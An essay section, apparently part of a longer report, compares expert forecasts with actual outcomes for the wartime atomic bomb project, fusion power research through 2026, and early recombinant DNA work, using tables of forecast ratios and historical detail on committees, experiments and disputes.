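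Frisch and Peierls assumed a target area about three times too large, an error that a note added in 1994 calls "a surprising slip". With the right area, the distance and the radius triple, and the mass grows 27-fold to about 16 kilograms. Their conclusion still held, because an airplane can carry 16 kilograms as easily as a pound. They had also already identified the critical size as the only uncertainty, and wrote that a small sample of separated uranium would resolve it.

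British uranium research had been close to ending. The memorandum revived it and led to a new government group, the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 its members wrote that they had started with "more skepticism than belief" and now considered a bomb practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). They had seen no chain reaction and had no useful quantity of uranium-235. They also warned that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale". A lump below the critical mass does not explode, so the bomb's developers could not test a small version first, as the Wrights had done with gliders.

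Lyman Briggs, who headed the American uranium committee, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and took the case directly to Ernest Lawrence in Berkeley. American views changed a great deal that year. In May, Compton's committee (discussed below) still assumed that an explosive had to work with slow neutrons. In November it called a devastating bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

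### The dates from 1941 to 1945

That committee, which the physicist Arthur Compton chaired for the National Academy of Sciences, made its first report on 17 May 1941. Its members gave better than even odds of a chain reaction in natural uranium and thought it might come within 18 months with enough support. They described two routes to a bomb. The first was to separate enough uranium-235, which would take three to five years on optimistic estimates. The second was to use element 94, later named plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and which chemists can separate far more easily. If this route worked, bombs might follow a year after the first chain reaction, but making them safe to use would take some years longer. The committee concluded that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945" and that its dates were more likely too early than too late.

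These dates were partly lucky. The committee was wrong about how a bomb would explode. It also thought graphite was less promising than beryllium or heavy water for slowing neutrons, and Fermi gave graphite only an even chance, yet he used it to achieve the first chain reaction. The committee also wrote that nuclear power for ships could hardly be important less than three years after a chain reaction. Such a "not before" forecast can be correct but give little information about when something will happen. The first nuclear submarine did not go to sea until 1955, twelve years after Fermi's experiment.

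The British were more optimistic. Engineers in industry told the MAUD Committee that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and another expert thought that the firing mechanism would cause no further delay. The committee made this date conditional on there being no major unforeseen difficulty and no considerable delay in starting. Britain never built the plant, and the United States did not commit itself on a large scale until September 1942. The material was ready in late July 1945, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 1.6. Counted from September 1942, the American work took about 1.2 times as long as the British had allowed, although it benefited from another year's research.

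On 6 November 1941 Compton's committee reported again to the National Academy of Sciences (1941). The committee could estimate the time "only very roughly", but it expected that all possible effort would produce bombs in significant quantity within three or four years. The bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months after the report. In January 1942 Compton, by then in charge of the chain-reaction work, set a timetable that called for a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945.

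General Leslie Groves took over the project in September 1942. In a memo dated 30 December 1944, he wrote that he expected the first uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August 1945. He and Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed President Roosevelt the same day, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*. By then the project had its plants and was mainly waiting for their output.

| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | What happened | Forecast ratio |
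|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction (National Academy of Sciences) | 17 May 1941 | within 18 months | 2 December 1942 | 18.5 ÷ 18 months = 1.03 |
| Bombs (National Academy of Sciences) | 17 May 1941 | not before 1945 | 16 July 1945 | right; 1.15 if read as 1 January 1945 |
| Material for a bomb (MAUD Committee) | July 1941 | end of 1943 | late July 1945 | 48 ÷ 29.5 months = 1.6 |
| Bombs in quantity (National Academy of Sciences) | 6 November 1941 | 3 to 4 years | two dropped in August 1945 | 3.75 ÷ 3.5 years = 1.07 |
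| Chain reaction (Compton) | January 1942 | January 1943 | 2 December 1942 | about 0.9 |
| A bomb (Compton) | January 1942 | January 1945 | 16 July 1945 | about 1.2 |
| Uranium bomb ready (Groves) | 30 December 1944 | about 1 August 1945 | dropped 6 August 1945 | 219 ÷ 214 days = 1.02 |

The November 1941 ratio uses the midpoint of the three-to-four-year range. The ratio would be 1.25 using three years and 0.94 using four. "Significant quantity" is also vague, since the United States had made material for only a few bombs by August 1945.

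The date of the plutonium bomb was harder to predict. The bomb needed *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, told Stimson on 23 April that scientific difficulties had ended earlier hopes of an implosion bomb in late spring, and that he now expected a test in early July. The test took place on 16 July, and Groves (1945), in *The Test*, reported a success "beyond the most optimistic expectations". In April he had predicted an explosion equal to 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, but by Ord's figures the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki gave about 21,000. Less than three months before the test, the head of the project had therefore predicted its date to within about two weeks but was wrong about the bomb's power by a factor of roughly four. His forecast for the simpler uranium bomb was more accurate. He predicted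 8,000 to 20,000 tons, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima gave about 13,000. Groves (1945), in *Plan of Operations*, expected on 24 July that the uranium bomb would be ready to leave its Pacific base between 1 and 10 August.

### Costs many times too low

The MAUD Committee estimated that a plant to separate a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million, then worth $20 million. Ord finds that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much to build, and about 70 times as much to run per bomb, as the British had estimated. At the end of the war the plants were producing a little under a kilogram a day, enough for a bomb every two months. This output was close to what the British had planned, and the difference was almost entirely in cost.

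Compton's committee did better in November 1941 but was still far off. It expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million. The uranium plants eventually cost at least $870 million. Its report did give a good estimate of the energy released, about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium, compared with about 200 for the Hiroshima bomb. Physicists could calculate the energy from measurements, while the cost depended on machines that nobody had designed. The committee warned that the engineering data for a better cost estimate did not exist.

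The low estimates may even have helped the project. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen in 1939 that it would cost about $2 billion. That cost also makes Bohr's skepticism look more reasonable. He had said that the United States would have to become one huge factory to build a bomb, and when he saw the scale of the project he joked that he had been right. At its peak, the project used about 0.4% of the country's output and 0.2% of its workers, a large share for one weapon but far less than he had predicted.

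### What the pile added

On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut off a chain reaction in a *pile*, a stack of graphite blocks with uranium inside. By then the American government had committed itself to the bomb. Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (August 1945), dates the approval of the reorganized program to a meeting on 16 December 1941. Roosevelt's senior advisers recommended a great expansion in June 1942. That September, Groves took charge and the work got the highest priority for supplies.

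For people who were already convinced, the pile settled whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction, a question on which Fermi had given graphite an even chance in May 1941. The result also meant that larger piles could make plutonium. It was strong evidence for the plutonium route (a high likelihood ratio) but much weaker evidence for the uranium bomb (a ratio not far above 1), which needed no pile and depended on isotope separation.

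The decisions made that December fit this reading. According to Groves, the project went ahead with three major plants, two to separate uranium and one to make plutonium, because the planners expected at least one method to fail. Thirteen days after the experiment, Vannevar Bush, who was in overall charge of American war research, asked the President to seek at least $315 million in *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942). His request shows that money on a new scale followed the pile, although planning for the plants had begun months earlier.

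The pile also did not reveal the worst problem ahead. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early unless the pieces come together extremely fast. The method used for uranium, a gun that fires one piece into another, is too slow, so the plutonium bomb had to use implosion. Ord wonders whether the Americans would have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen this difficulty. *The Manhattan Project*, a history, dates the change in the project's prospects "from doubtful to probable" to between July 1944 and April 1945, well after the pile.

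### Germany, the Soviet Union and Hiroshima

Scientists in other countries had access to much the same published physics in 1939 but came to different conclusions. Germany organized first and had an army office for nuclear research by the time war broke out. But German physicists wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, perhaps because their samples were impure, so they depended on scarce heavy water. Ord finds no sign that they considered a bomb using fast neutrons. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. This forecast was correct for Germany, partly because it led the army to give the work lower priority. German physicists did not try the efficient arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

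The Allies could not see this. Groves wrote in April 1945 that reports of an imminent German atomic bomb had been coming from neutral countries since 1941. The reports were false, but they were believable because Allied scientists respected their German colleagues and knew that Germany had started early.

Soviet physicists also quickly saw that a bomb might be possible. In 1939 Igor Tamm reportedly told students that fission meant a bomb that could destroy a city to a radius of perhaps ten kilometers. But the work became a lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. Soviet researchers also considered only reactors that mixed uranium and graphite evenly, and concluded that these would need enriched uranium. They learned of this oversight from spies in 1943. One of the spies had supplied a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, but in 1943 the Soviet program still had only about 20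 scientists and 30 support staff.

Secrecy had mixed effects. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, and American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. Yet Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in an American journal that year, and the Germans apparently missed it. Soviet scientists also noticed that well-known American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

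Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important secrets. Before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, a government that started a bomb program might spend a fortune and still have no weapon, and it could not tell whether the work would take years or decades. The attack showed everyone that a bomb could be built. The Soviet Union expanded its program immediately afterward and tested a bomb in 1949. Insiders in Chicago had watched the first chain reaction almost three years before the attack, but the public, which had read about uranium bombs in newspapers in 1939 and little since, did not learn that one was feasible until it was used.

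### Forecasts or targets

These dates may have been accurate more because of the spending than because of the forecasters' skill. The American program cost $15 million in its first three years of government support and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Groves built several kinds of separation plant at once, and the project also pursued two kinds of bomb. With a budget this large, managers can often meet a date by spending more, and the errors then appear in the cost. The cost estimates were wrong by much larger factors than the dates.

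Ord also sees real skill in the timetable. After three years of intense work, the project dropped two very different bombs within three days of each other, which he credits partly to accurate prediction. The three-day gap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the timing of the attacks also depended on weather and orders, and the plutonium bomb had already passed its test three weeks before Hiroshima. The 1941 forecasts are better evidence, because Compton's committee did not control the money, had no date to defend, and openly stated that its estimate of three or four years assumed the country made all possible effort.

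A conditional forecast like that can be accurate without predicting when a bomb will arrive. A reader in November 1941 also had to guess whether any government would make the effort. All five major powers that Ord compares had atomic programs during the war, but only the United States finished a bomb before it ended. Someone who applied the committee's estimate of three or four years to Germany or the Soviet Union would have been badly wrong.

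Money also sped up some kinds of work more than others. Ord distinguishes steady progress that large budgets can buy from progress that depends on a few people's insight. Once the methods for separating isotopes worked, progress was mostly of the steady kind, and Groves's date for the uranium bomb did not slip after December 1944. Implosion needed new ideas about how to shape explosions, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The date for the implosion bomb slipped from late spring to July, even though the project could buy almost anything it wanted.

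## Fusion power, 1955 to 2026: real milestones and dates that kept slipping

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Physicists have been trying to make electricity this way since the early 1950s. They had one famous false alarm, in 1958, and at least two real milestones, in 1969 and 2022. No fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it used, and most of the dates that insiders set for a power plant passed long ago.

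### What a reactor has to achieve

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures of at least about 100 million degrees. Fuel that hot is a *plasma*, a gas of loose electrons and bare nuclei, and it cools if it touches a wall. Some machines hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

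The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, and must keep its heat for long enough. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, review the rule that relates these three quantities to the energy produced, called the Lawson criterion. Its simplest form describes a plasma that heats itself:

heating by fusion ≥ heat lost

(n² ÷ 4) × R × E ≥ 3nT ÷ τ

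Here n is the density of nuclei, T is the temperature, and τ, the confinement time, is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. R measures how readily two nuclei fuse at that temperature. E is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the plasma, about a fifth, since a neutron carries off the rest. Rearranging gives

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² ÷ (R × E)

Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, R rises roughly with the square of T, so the right-hand side hardly changes. Physicists can therefore judge an experiment by one number, the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. At 170 million degrees, a magnetic machine whose plasma is 250,000 times thinner than air has to hold its heat for about two seconds. A laser machine needs only about a ten-billionth of a second because it makes the fuel much denser than lead.

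*Gain*, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in, so its value depends on which energy counts as input. Fuel gain counts only the energy that the fuel absorbs. Scientific gain counts all the heating energy delivered to the plasma or target. A power company cares about the gain of the whole plant, measured in electricity. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) plots the scientific gain of past experiments by date.

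Suppose a plant's heating system turns half of its electricity into heat in the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of the heat from the plasma back into electricity. For every 100 units of electricity used, 50 reach the plasma. At a scientific gain of 1, fusion adds another 50, and the turbines make 40 units of electricity from the total. The plant would need a gain of 4 to replace the electricity used for heating, and more to run its magnets and pumps.

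### ZETA, 1958

ZETA was a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. It ran a strong current through deuterium, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the plasma. Earlier machines of this kind had held a plasma for a few millionths of a second, while ZETA held one for thousandths. On 30 August 1957 it began emitting about a million neutrons per pulse. Deuterium nuclei emit neutrons when they fuse. Light from impurities in the plasma suggested a temperature of 1 to 5 million degrees, at which fusion should have produced the number of neutrons the team counted, to within a factor of two.

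About 400 journalists attended a press conference at Harwell in late January 1958, according to *Sixty years ago*, a history by the international fusion project ITER. John Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, began by saying nobody had proved that the neutrons came from the heat of the plasma. When reporters pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!"

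Cockcroft's estimate for fusion power was much more cautious than the headlines. He told Time that it would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. Parliamentary records show that the minister R. A. Butler warned the House of Commons that research "of uncertain duration" remained, and that the Liberal leader Jo Grimond replied that the development "certainly will take place".

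The neutrons were weak evidence of true fusion. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had told an audience at Harwell that Soviet machines also gave off neutrons, which had at first been mistaken for a product of fusion. American teams had made the same mistake. Since neutrons were likely to appear with or without true fusion, their likelihood ratio was not far above 1. The claim rested mainly on the temperature, which the team had inferred indirectly. Lyman Spitzer, who had started American fusion research, calculated that ZETA could not have heated its plasma to 5 million degrees in so short a time. Stirling Colgate and two colleagues estimated the temperature in such machines from how well the plasma conducted electricity, and got about a tenth of the reported figure.

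Basil Rose, who worked on another machine in the same hangar, established where the neutrons came from in February and March. If they had come from random collisions in a hot gas, they should have looked the same in every direction. Rose detected a clear difference between directions, and it reversed when he reversed ZETA's current. Electric fields in the unstable plasma had been driving some nuclei into slower ones, as in a small particle accelerator. According to Time, Harwell's director announced in May that the neutrons did not come from uniformly hot deuterium. The laboratory estimated that this was true of at least 95% of them.

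ZETA was a worse kind of false alarm than the 1954 translation program. That program really had translated its sentences, but Harwell was wrong about what its machine had done. Rose needed only a few weeks and a detector already in the building to find the error, so the laboratory could have checked the result before it invited the press.

### The T-3 tokamak, 1968 to 1969

Ten years later, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Lev Artsimovich reported results from a Soviet machine called T-3. It was a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped device whose external magnets produce a much stronger field than the current in the plasma does. According to ITER, he described plasmas that lasted 20 milliseconds at 10 million degrees. Physicists now knew ZETA's true temperature, and the electrons in T-3 were about a hundred times as hot as those in ZETA.

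Many of Artsimovich's listeners, again including Spitzer, suspected another error in an indirect measurement. He had dismissed the ZETA claim himself, and he responded by inviting a British team to bring a laser to Moscow and measure the temperature. Light changes slightly in wavelength when it scatters off moving electrons, and faster electrons spread the wavelengths more, so the spread gives the temperature directly. British physicists had developed the technique on ZETA after 1958. The team confirmed the high temperatures and published its results in November 1969.

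Laboratories elsewhere switched to tokamaks within months. Princeton had built its program on the stellarator, which Spitzer invented, but by 1970 it had converted its largest one to a tokamak and was running it. By 1976 the United States had tokamaks at several laboratories and much larger ones under construction.

Spitzer doubted the reported temperature both times, rightly in 1958 and wrongly in 1968, so an outsider could not have used his opinion to tell the true claim from the false one. In both cases, a second measurement showed whether the claim was true. The T-3 measurement was especially convincing because a rival laboratory made it, with a method that didn't share the weaknesses of the first. It showed which design worked best, but not when a power plant would come, since T-3's plasma was still ten times too cool and held its heat far too briefly.

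### The National Ignition Facility, 2022

On 5 December 2022, 192 laser beams at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target containing a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a scientific gain of about 1.5. No laboratory had exceeded a scientific gain of 1 before, though the facility had passed an easier threshold, a fuel gain of 1, in 2013. Later shots released more, including one in April 2025 that released 8.6 megajoules.

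The facility as a whole was far from breaking even, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those two. With turbines that turn 40% of the heat into electricity, it would need a gain of more than 350 to break even. This comparison is a little unfair to laser fusion, because the facility's main purpose is nuclear weapons research and its designers did not try to make the lasers efficient. Lasers twenty times as efficient would lower the required gain to about 18. But a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, with a cheap new target each time, while this facility fires at most a few times a day.

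The people closest to the result did not take it to mean that fusion power would come soon. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told reporters that with enough effort and investment, a few decades of research could enable scientists to build a power plant. Hydrogen bombs had shown in the 1950s that compressed fuel burns, and the 2022 shot proved that a laser could start the burning, which many physicists had come to doubt.

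### The dates

The best-known early forecast came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955. Modern Power Systems recounts that he predicted electricity from fusion within a couple of decades. When reporters at the next conference, in 1958, asked how much longer it would take, he replied "Twenty minus two". In his 1955 speech, however, Bhabha predicted only a way to release fusion energy under control, a looser endpoint than electricity. If the 2022 shot counts as reaching that endpoint, it took 67 years instead of 20, a final ratio of about 3.4.

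In 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration made a much more careful forecast. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* described five levels of effort, called "Logics", and gave a date for a demonstration reactor at every level except the lowest. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
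|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | might never be built | not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Slow programs were not cheaper overall, because they had more years of operating costs. The planners also allowed for disappointing scientific results. In their pessimistic case for the tokamak, the third program would finish in 2005.

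Private companies have since set earlier dates than most governments. Helion said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, could generate more electricity than it consumed as soon as 2024. In 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a power plant by 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, planned in 2021 to have its tokamak, SPARC, running in 2025.

In the table below, "so far" marks a lower bound for an endpoint that has not arrived.

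| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from fusion (Bhabha) | 1955 | about 1975 | none yet | 3.6 so far |
| Fusion power (Cockcroft's best guess) | 1958 | about 1978 | none yet | 3.4 so far |
| Fusion power (Cockcroft's latest date) | 1958 | 2008 | none yet | 1.4 so far |
| US demonstration reactor, aggressive program | 1976 | 1998 | none yet | 2.3 so far |
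| US demonstration reactor, new official plan | 1990 | 2020 | none yet | 1.2 so far |
| Gain above 1 at the National Ignition Facility | 2009 | September 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 |
| Net electricity from Polaris (Helion) | 2021 | 2024 | none reported by September 2026 | 1.6 so far |
| SPARC running (Commonwealth) | 2021 | 2025 | not running in August 2026 | 1.2 so far |
| Power for Microsoft (Helion) | 2023 | 2028 | not yet due | 0.6 so far |

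Cockcroft sensibly gave a range, but even its upper end of fifty years was too short. His and Bhabha's forecasts are among the worst here despite their expertise, perhaps because nobody in the 1950s knew how badly hot plasma leaks heat. Helion's dates call for caution for a different reason. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company's bold promises helped it raise $1.5 billion, so it had a reason to announce an early date whatever its engineers thought most likely.

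### Whether money explains the delay

Fusion researchers often say their forecasts failed because governments never funded the work, and this is largely true of the 1976 plan. The plan's aggressive program needed between $648 million and $879 million in almost every year of the 1980s, in 1978 dollars, and would have spent more than half its total by 1990. By then the United States had spent less than a third of what the plan implied for the whole effort. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century but did not provide the money.

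The 1998 date was therefore never tested. Counting it as a plain failure, as in the ratio of 2.3, is wrong, but so is assuming that more money would have made it come true. The planners' warning that a reactor might never be built at the lowest level of effort has held up better. The wartime bomb project got its money and mostly met its dates, but anyone forecasting a date for fusion in 1976 had to predict congressional funding as well as the behavior of plasma.

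The defense doesn't cover Bhabha or Cockcroft, who attached no budget to their dates. It is also weak for the large machines that governments did fund. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration expected Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982, after about 1.3 times the planned time, and never reached a scientific gain of 1. The National Ignition Facility had its lasers by 2009 but took almost fourteen more years to reach ignition, which its managers had planned to do in three and a half. ITER's members agreed in 2006 to build a tokamak that would make its first plasma in 2016, and in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034.

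Physics caused some of the delays. Small eddies in a tokamak's plasma carry heat outward much faster than simple collisions would. In the early 1980s physicists found that this turbulence grew worse as they heated the plasma more strongly, so confinement times fell just when the new machines required longer ones. In 1982 German researchers discovered a plasma state, now called H-mode, that roughly doubled the confinement time. At the National Ignition Facility, the fuel compressed unevenly, and computer models had made the task look easier than it was. Extra money could have paid for more experiments and bigger machines, but nobody could have known in advance how much these problems would require.

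The materials problem is a better argument for the researchers. Neutrons carry about 80% of the energy released by deuterium and tritium fuel, and they damage the reactor's walls and make them radioactive. The 1976 planners already knew this. They listed 21 areas of work for a demonstration reactor, 17 of them in engineering, including materials, tritium handling and maintenance. They also wanted a special reactor to test materials and components. It was the most expensive of their proposed supporting facilities, and the United States never built it.

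Lack of money probably explains most of the gap between the 1976 dates and the present, but much less of the gap between the 1950s forecasts and the present. The planners' pessimistic case added only seven years for unfavorable physics results, which seems too little given the later record of well-funded machines.

### Fusion in late 2026

Private investors now provide some of the funding that governments never did. Commonwealth raised another $1 billion in August 2026, after $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That month, its chief executive said SPARC was "about 80% complete", according to Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026).

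Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the CFS blog, that the company expects to start SPARC "in coming months". It plans to begin with gentle test plasmas and then run stronger pulses. SPARC relies on new superconducting magnets, because a stronger field holds a hot plasma in a smaller machine. The company tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets. It thinks SPARC could pass a gain of 1 either at the full magnetic field of 12.2 tesla with ordinary confinement or at a weaker field in H-mode. The design target is a gain above 10, which leaves a wide margin.

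Helion has weakened its public goals. Neuhauser found that the company had dropped the goal of "net electricity" for Polaris and now aims only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which a machine could do while consuming far more than it makes. On its website, Helion also no longer predicts that its first power plant will produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. A Helion executive said that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, but this matters less than the new wording because Helion had always described a ramp-up period before full power.

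Two physicists also published objections to Helion's design in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design also requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, and Karl Lackner argued that they probably could not do so in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than past estimates assume and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Nobody outside the company can settle this yet, because Helion publishes much less than its competitors. An independent measurement like the one Artsimovich invited would help.

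If SPARC passes a gain of 1, it will be the first magnetic machine to do so, but the result should not change expert forecasts much. Commonwealth's chief science officer told Shankland that plasma physicists who reviewed the design had always expected it to succeed if the magnets could be built, so a failure would be more informative than a success. A success would also leave open the problems of materials, tritium and cost that a power plant has to solve. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that Commonwealth applied in 2026 to connect its first plant, ARC, to the grid in the 2030s.

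## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982: biologists who raised the alarm themselves

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In early 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and two co-workers joined pieces of bacterial DNA in a test tube and got living bacteria to copy the result. The technique led to an approved drug in less than ten years, while fusion research has not produced a power plant after seventy.

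Other biologists grasped the importance of recombinant DNA within three months. Biologists publicly warned about their own work, whereas some physicists had tried to keep their fission results secret in 1939. The harms the biologists feared have not appeared. The technique was much less useful for predicting gene therapy, which took decades longer to arrive than the first recombinant drugs.

### Cutting, joining and copying a gene

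DNA consists of two strands, each a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, abbreviated A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for one protein. Before 1973, biologists had almost no way to separate a single gene from the rest of an animal's DNA.

Boyer studied EcoRI, an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy foreign DNA. It cuts wherever it meets the sequence GAATTC. If the four letters were equally common and in random order, this sequence would appear about once in every

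4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 letters,

so most of the resulting pieces are long enough to hold at least one gene. The enzyme cuts the two strands at slightly different points, which leaves a short single-stranded tail, AATT, at each end. These tails pair with one another, so any two pieces cut by EcoRI can stick together, whatever organisms they came from. A second enzyme then seals the joint.

Cohen worked on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. Many plasmids carry genes for resistance to antibiotics. His laboratory could get plasmids into the gut bacterium *E. coli* by treating the bacteria with calcium chloride. Few bacteria take up a plasmid, but if it carries a resistance gene, an antibiotic will kill the rest. Each survivor grows into a colony that copies the plasmid along with any gene joined to it. Biologists call this *cloning*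 the gene.

In *Construction of Biologically Functional Bacterial Plasmids In Vitro*, Cohen, Chang and colleagues (1973) mixed two plasmids that gave bacteria resistance to different antibiotics. When they cut the DNA and sealed it with an enzyme, they got about 570 colonies resistant to both drugs per microgram of each plasmid, compared with 70 without the sealing enzyme. Uncut plasmids also gave about 200, so double resistance alone did not show that two plasmids had joined. The three colonies they examined from the uncut mixture contained two separate rings of DNA, while the four from the cut DNA each contained a single ring with both resistance genes.

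Biologists had doubted that genes could survive in a distantly related species. Cohen and his technician Annie Chang therefore moved a penicillin-resistance gene from *Staphylococcus*, an unrelated bacterium, into *E. coli*, where it worked. Later in 1973 they and Boyer's group cloned DNA from a frog. The method was general, and Cohen (2013) writes in *DNA cloning* that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could use it.

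### From a result to a moratorium in sixteen months

Cohen and Boyer planned the experiment in November 1972, at a conference in Hawaii. Their colleagues were unsure it would work. Stanley Falkow, a plasmid expert who heard the plan, asked them to let him know if it did, and a senior Stanford colleague expected such a messy design to produce nothing interpretable. By March 1973 they knew that it worked. In *Wonderful Life*, a 2009 interview with Gitschier, Boyer said that when he saw the results he knew he could isolate any DNA that EcoRI cut. He was recalling this decades later, but the 1973 paper supports his account, since it ends by suggesting that the procedure could be used with genes from higher organisms.

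Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting. A listener remarked that they could now join any DNAs they wanted. The next morning the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, held a special session, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, dated 17 July, warned that someone might create hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". The experiment was not published until November.

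Concern about recombinant DNA predated the 1973 experiment. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack objected to plans in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*. Berg dropped the plan, which would probably have failed anyway because the laboratory's way of joining the DNA disrupted a gene that the carrier DNA needed to copy itself. The 1973 method worked, and many more people could use it.

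Many biologists still did not see why the work mattered. When Cohen spoke about the frog DNA in early 1974, few people came, and one of them asked why anyone would want to put frog DNA into bacteria.

The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 its members, who by then included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance or join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. They asked only for caution with other animal genes. The letter abruptly changed public opinion. In May *The New York Times* had written hopefully about uses in medicine and farming, but after the letter, Cohen recalls, people reasoned that the danger must be terrible if the researchers themselves were worried.

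In February 1975, less than two years after the first result, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to replace the moratorium with rules. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

### The dissenters

In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history recorded in 1995, Cohen (2009) says he voted against the final statement and saw only two other hands go up, those of Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates. Cohen objected to approving a document that the organizers had not yet written, because its details would determine what scientists could do. Lederberg argued that controls would obstruct research and that scientists had done far more dangerous experiments for years without a public outcry. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now doubted that the rules had any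 basis.

Cohen also says that several colleagues privately agreed with him but were afraid to vote that way in front of the press. His account is partisan, since he later lobbied against legislation on the research and was a co-inventor on the patents. However, a *Washington Post* article from March 1975 confirms that he challenged the organizers at the meeting.

Other critics thought the scientists were reckless. In 1977 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked whether a few ambitious scientists had the right to counteract four billion years of evolution. Cohen replied that medicine does so all the time, because evolution also produced typhoid and cancer.

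Experts tended to worry about other people's experiments but not their own. Berg's first committee consisted mostly of tumor-virus specialists, who were suspicious of any work with antibiotic-resistance genes. Cohen knew those genes well and was less worried about most of them. He complained that the proposed rules restricted exchanges between harmless bacteria while allowing some tumor-virus DNA. Each group may have understood its own work better, but each also had an interest in continuing it. Cohen had evidence that his plasmids worked, but there had been no accidents to learn from. The disagreement shows why insiders' forecasts of what a technique can do deserve more trust than their forecasts of its harms.

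### When the products would come

Cohen and Boyer immediately foresaw making insulin and growth hormone in bacteria, according to Hughes's *Genentech* (2011), but they don't seem to have set a date. In 1967, before the recombinant DNA method existed, the biochemist Marshall Nirenberg guessed in *Science* that scientists might program bacteria with synthetic genetic messages within five years if they intensified their efforts. It took ten years to make the first human hormone from a synthetic gene in bacteria, a forecast ratio of 2.

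The other dated estimate is a recollection. The retailer desertcart's listing for Hughes's book quotes an unnamed person from the period who had thought practical applications were "five to ten years away", so there was no rush to start. If this person held that view in early 1976, the first approved drug came near the middle of the range, with a ratio of about 0.9. But one vague recollection is weak evidence that biologists in general could forecast well.

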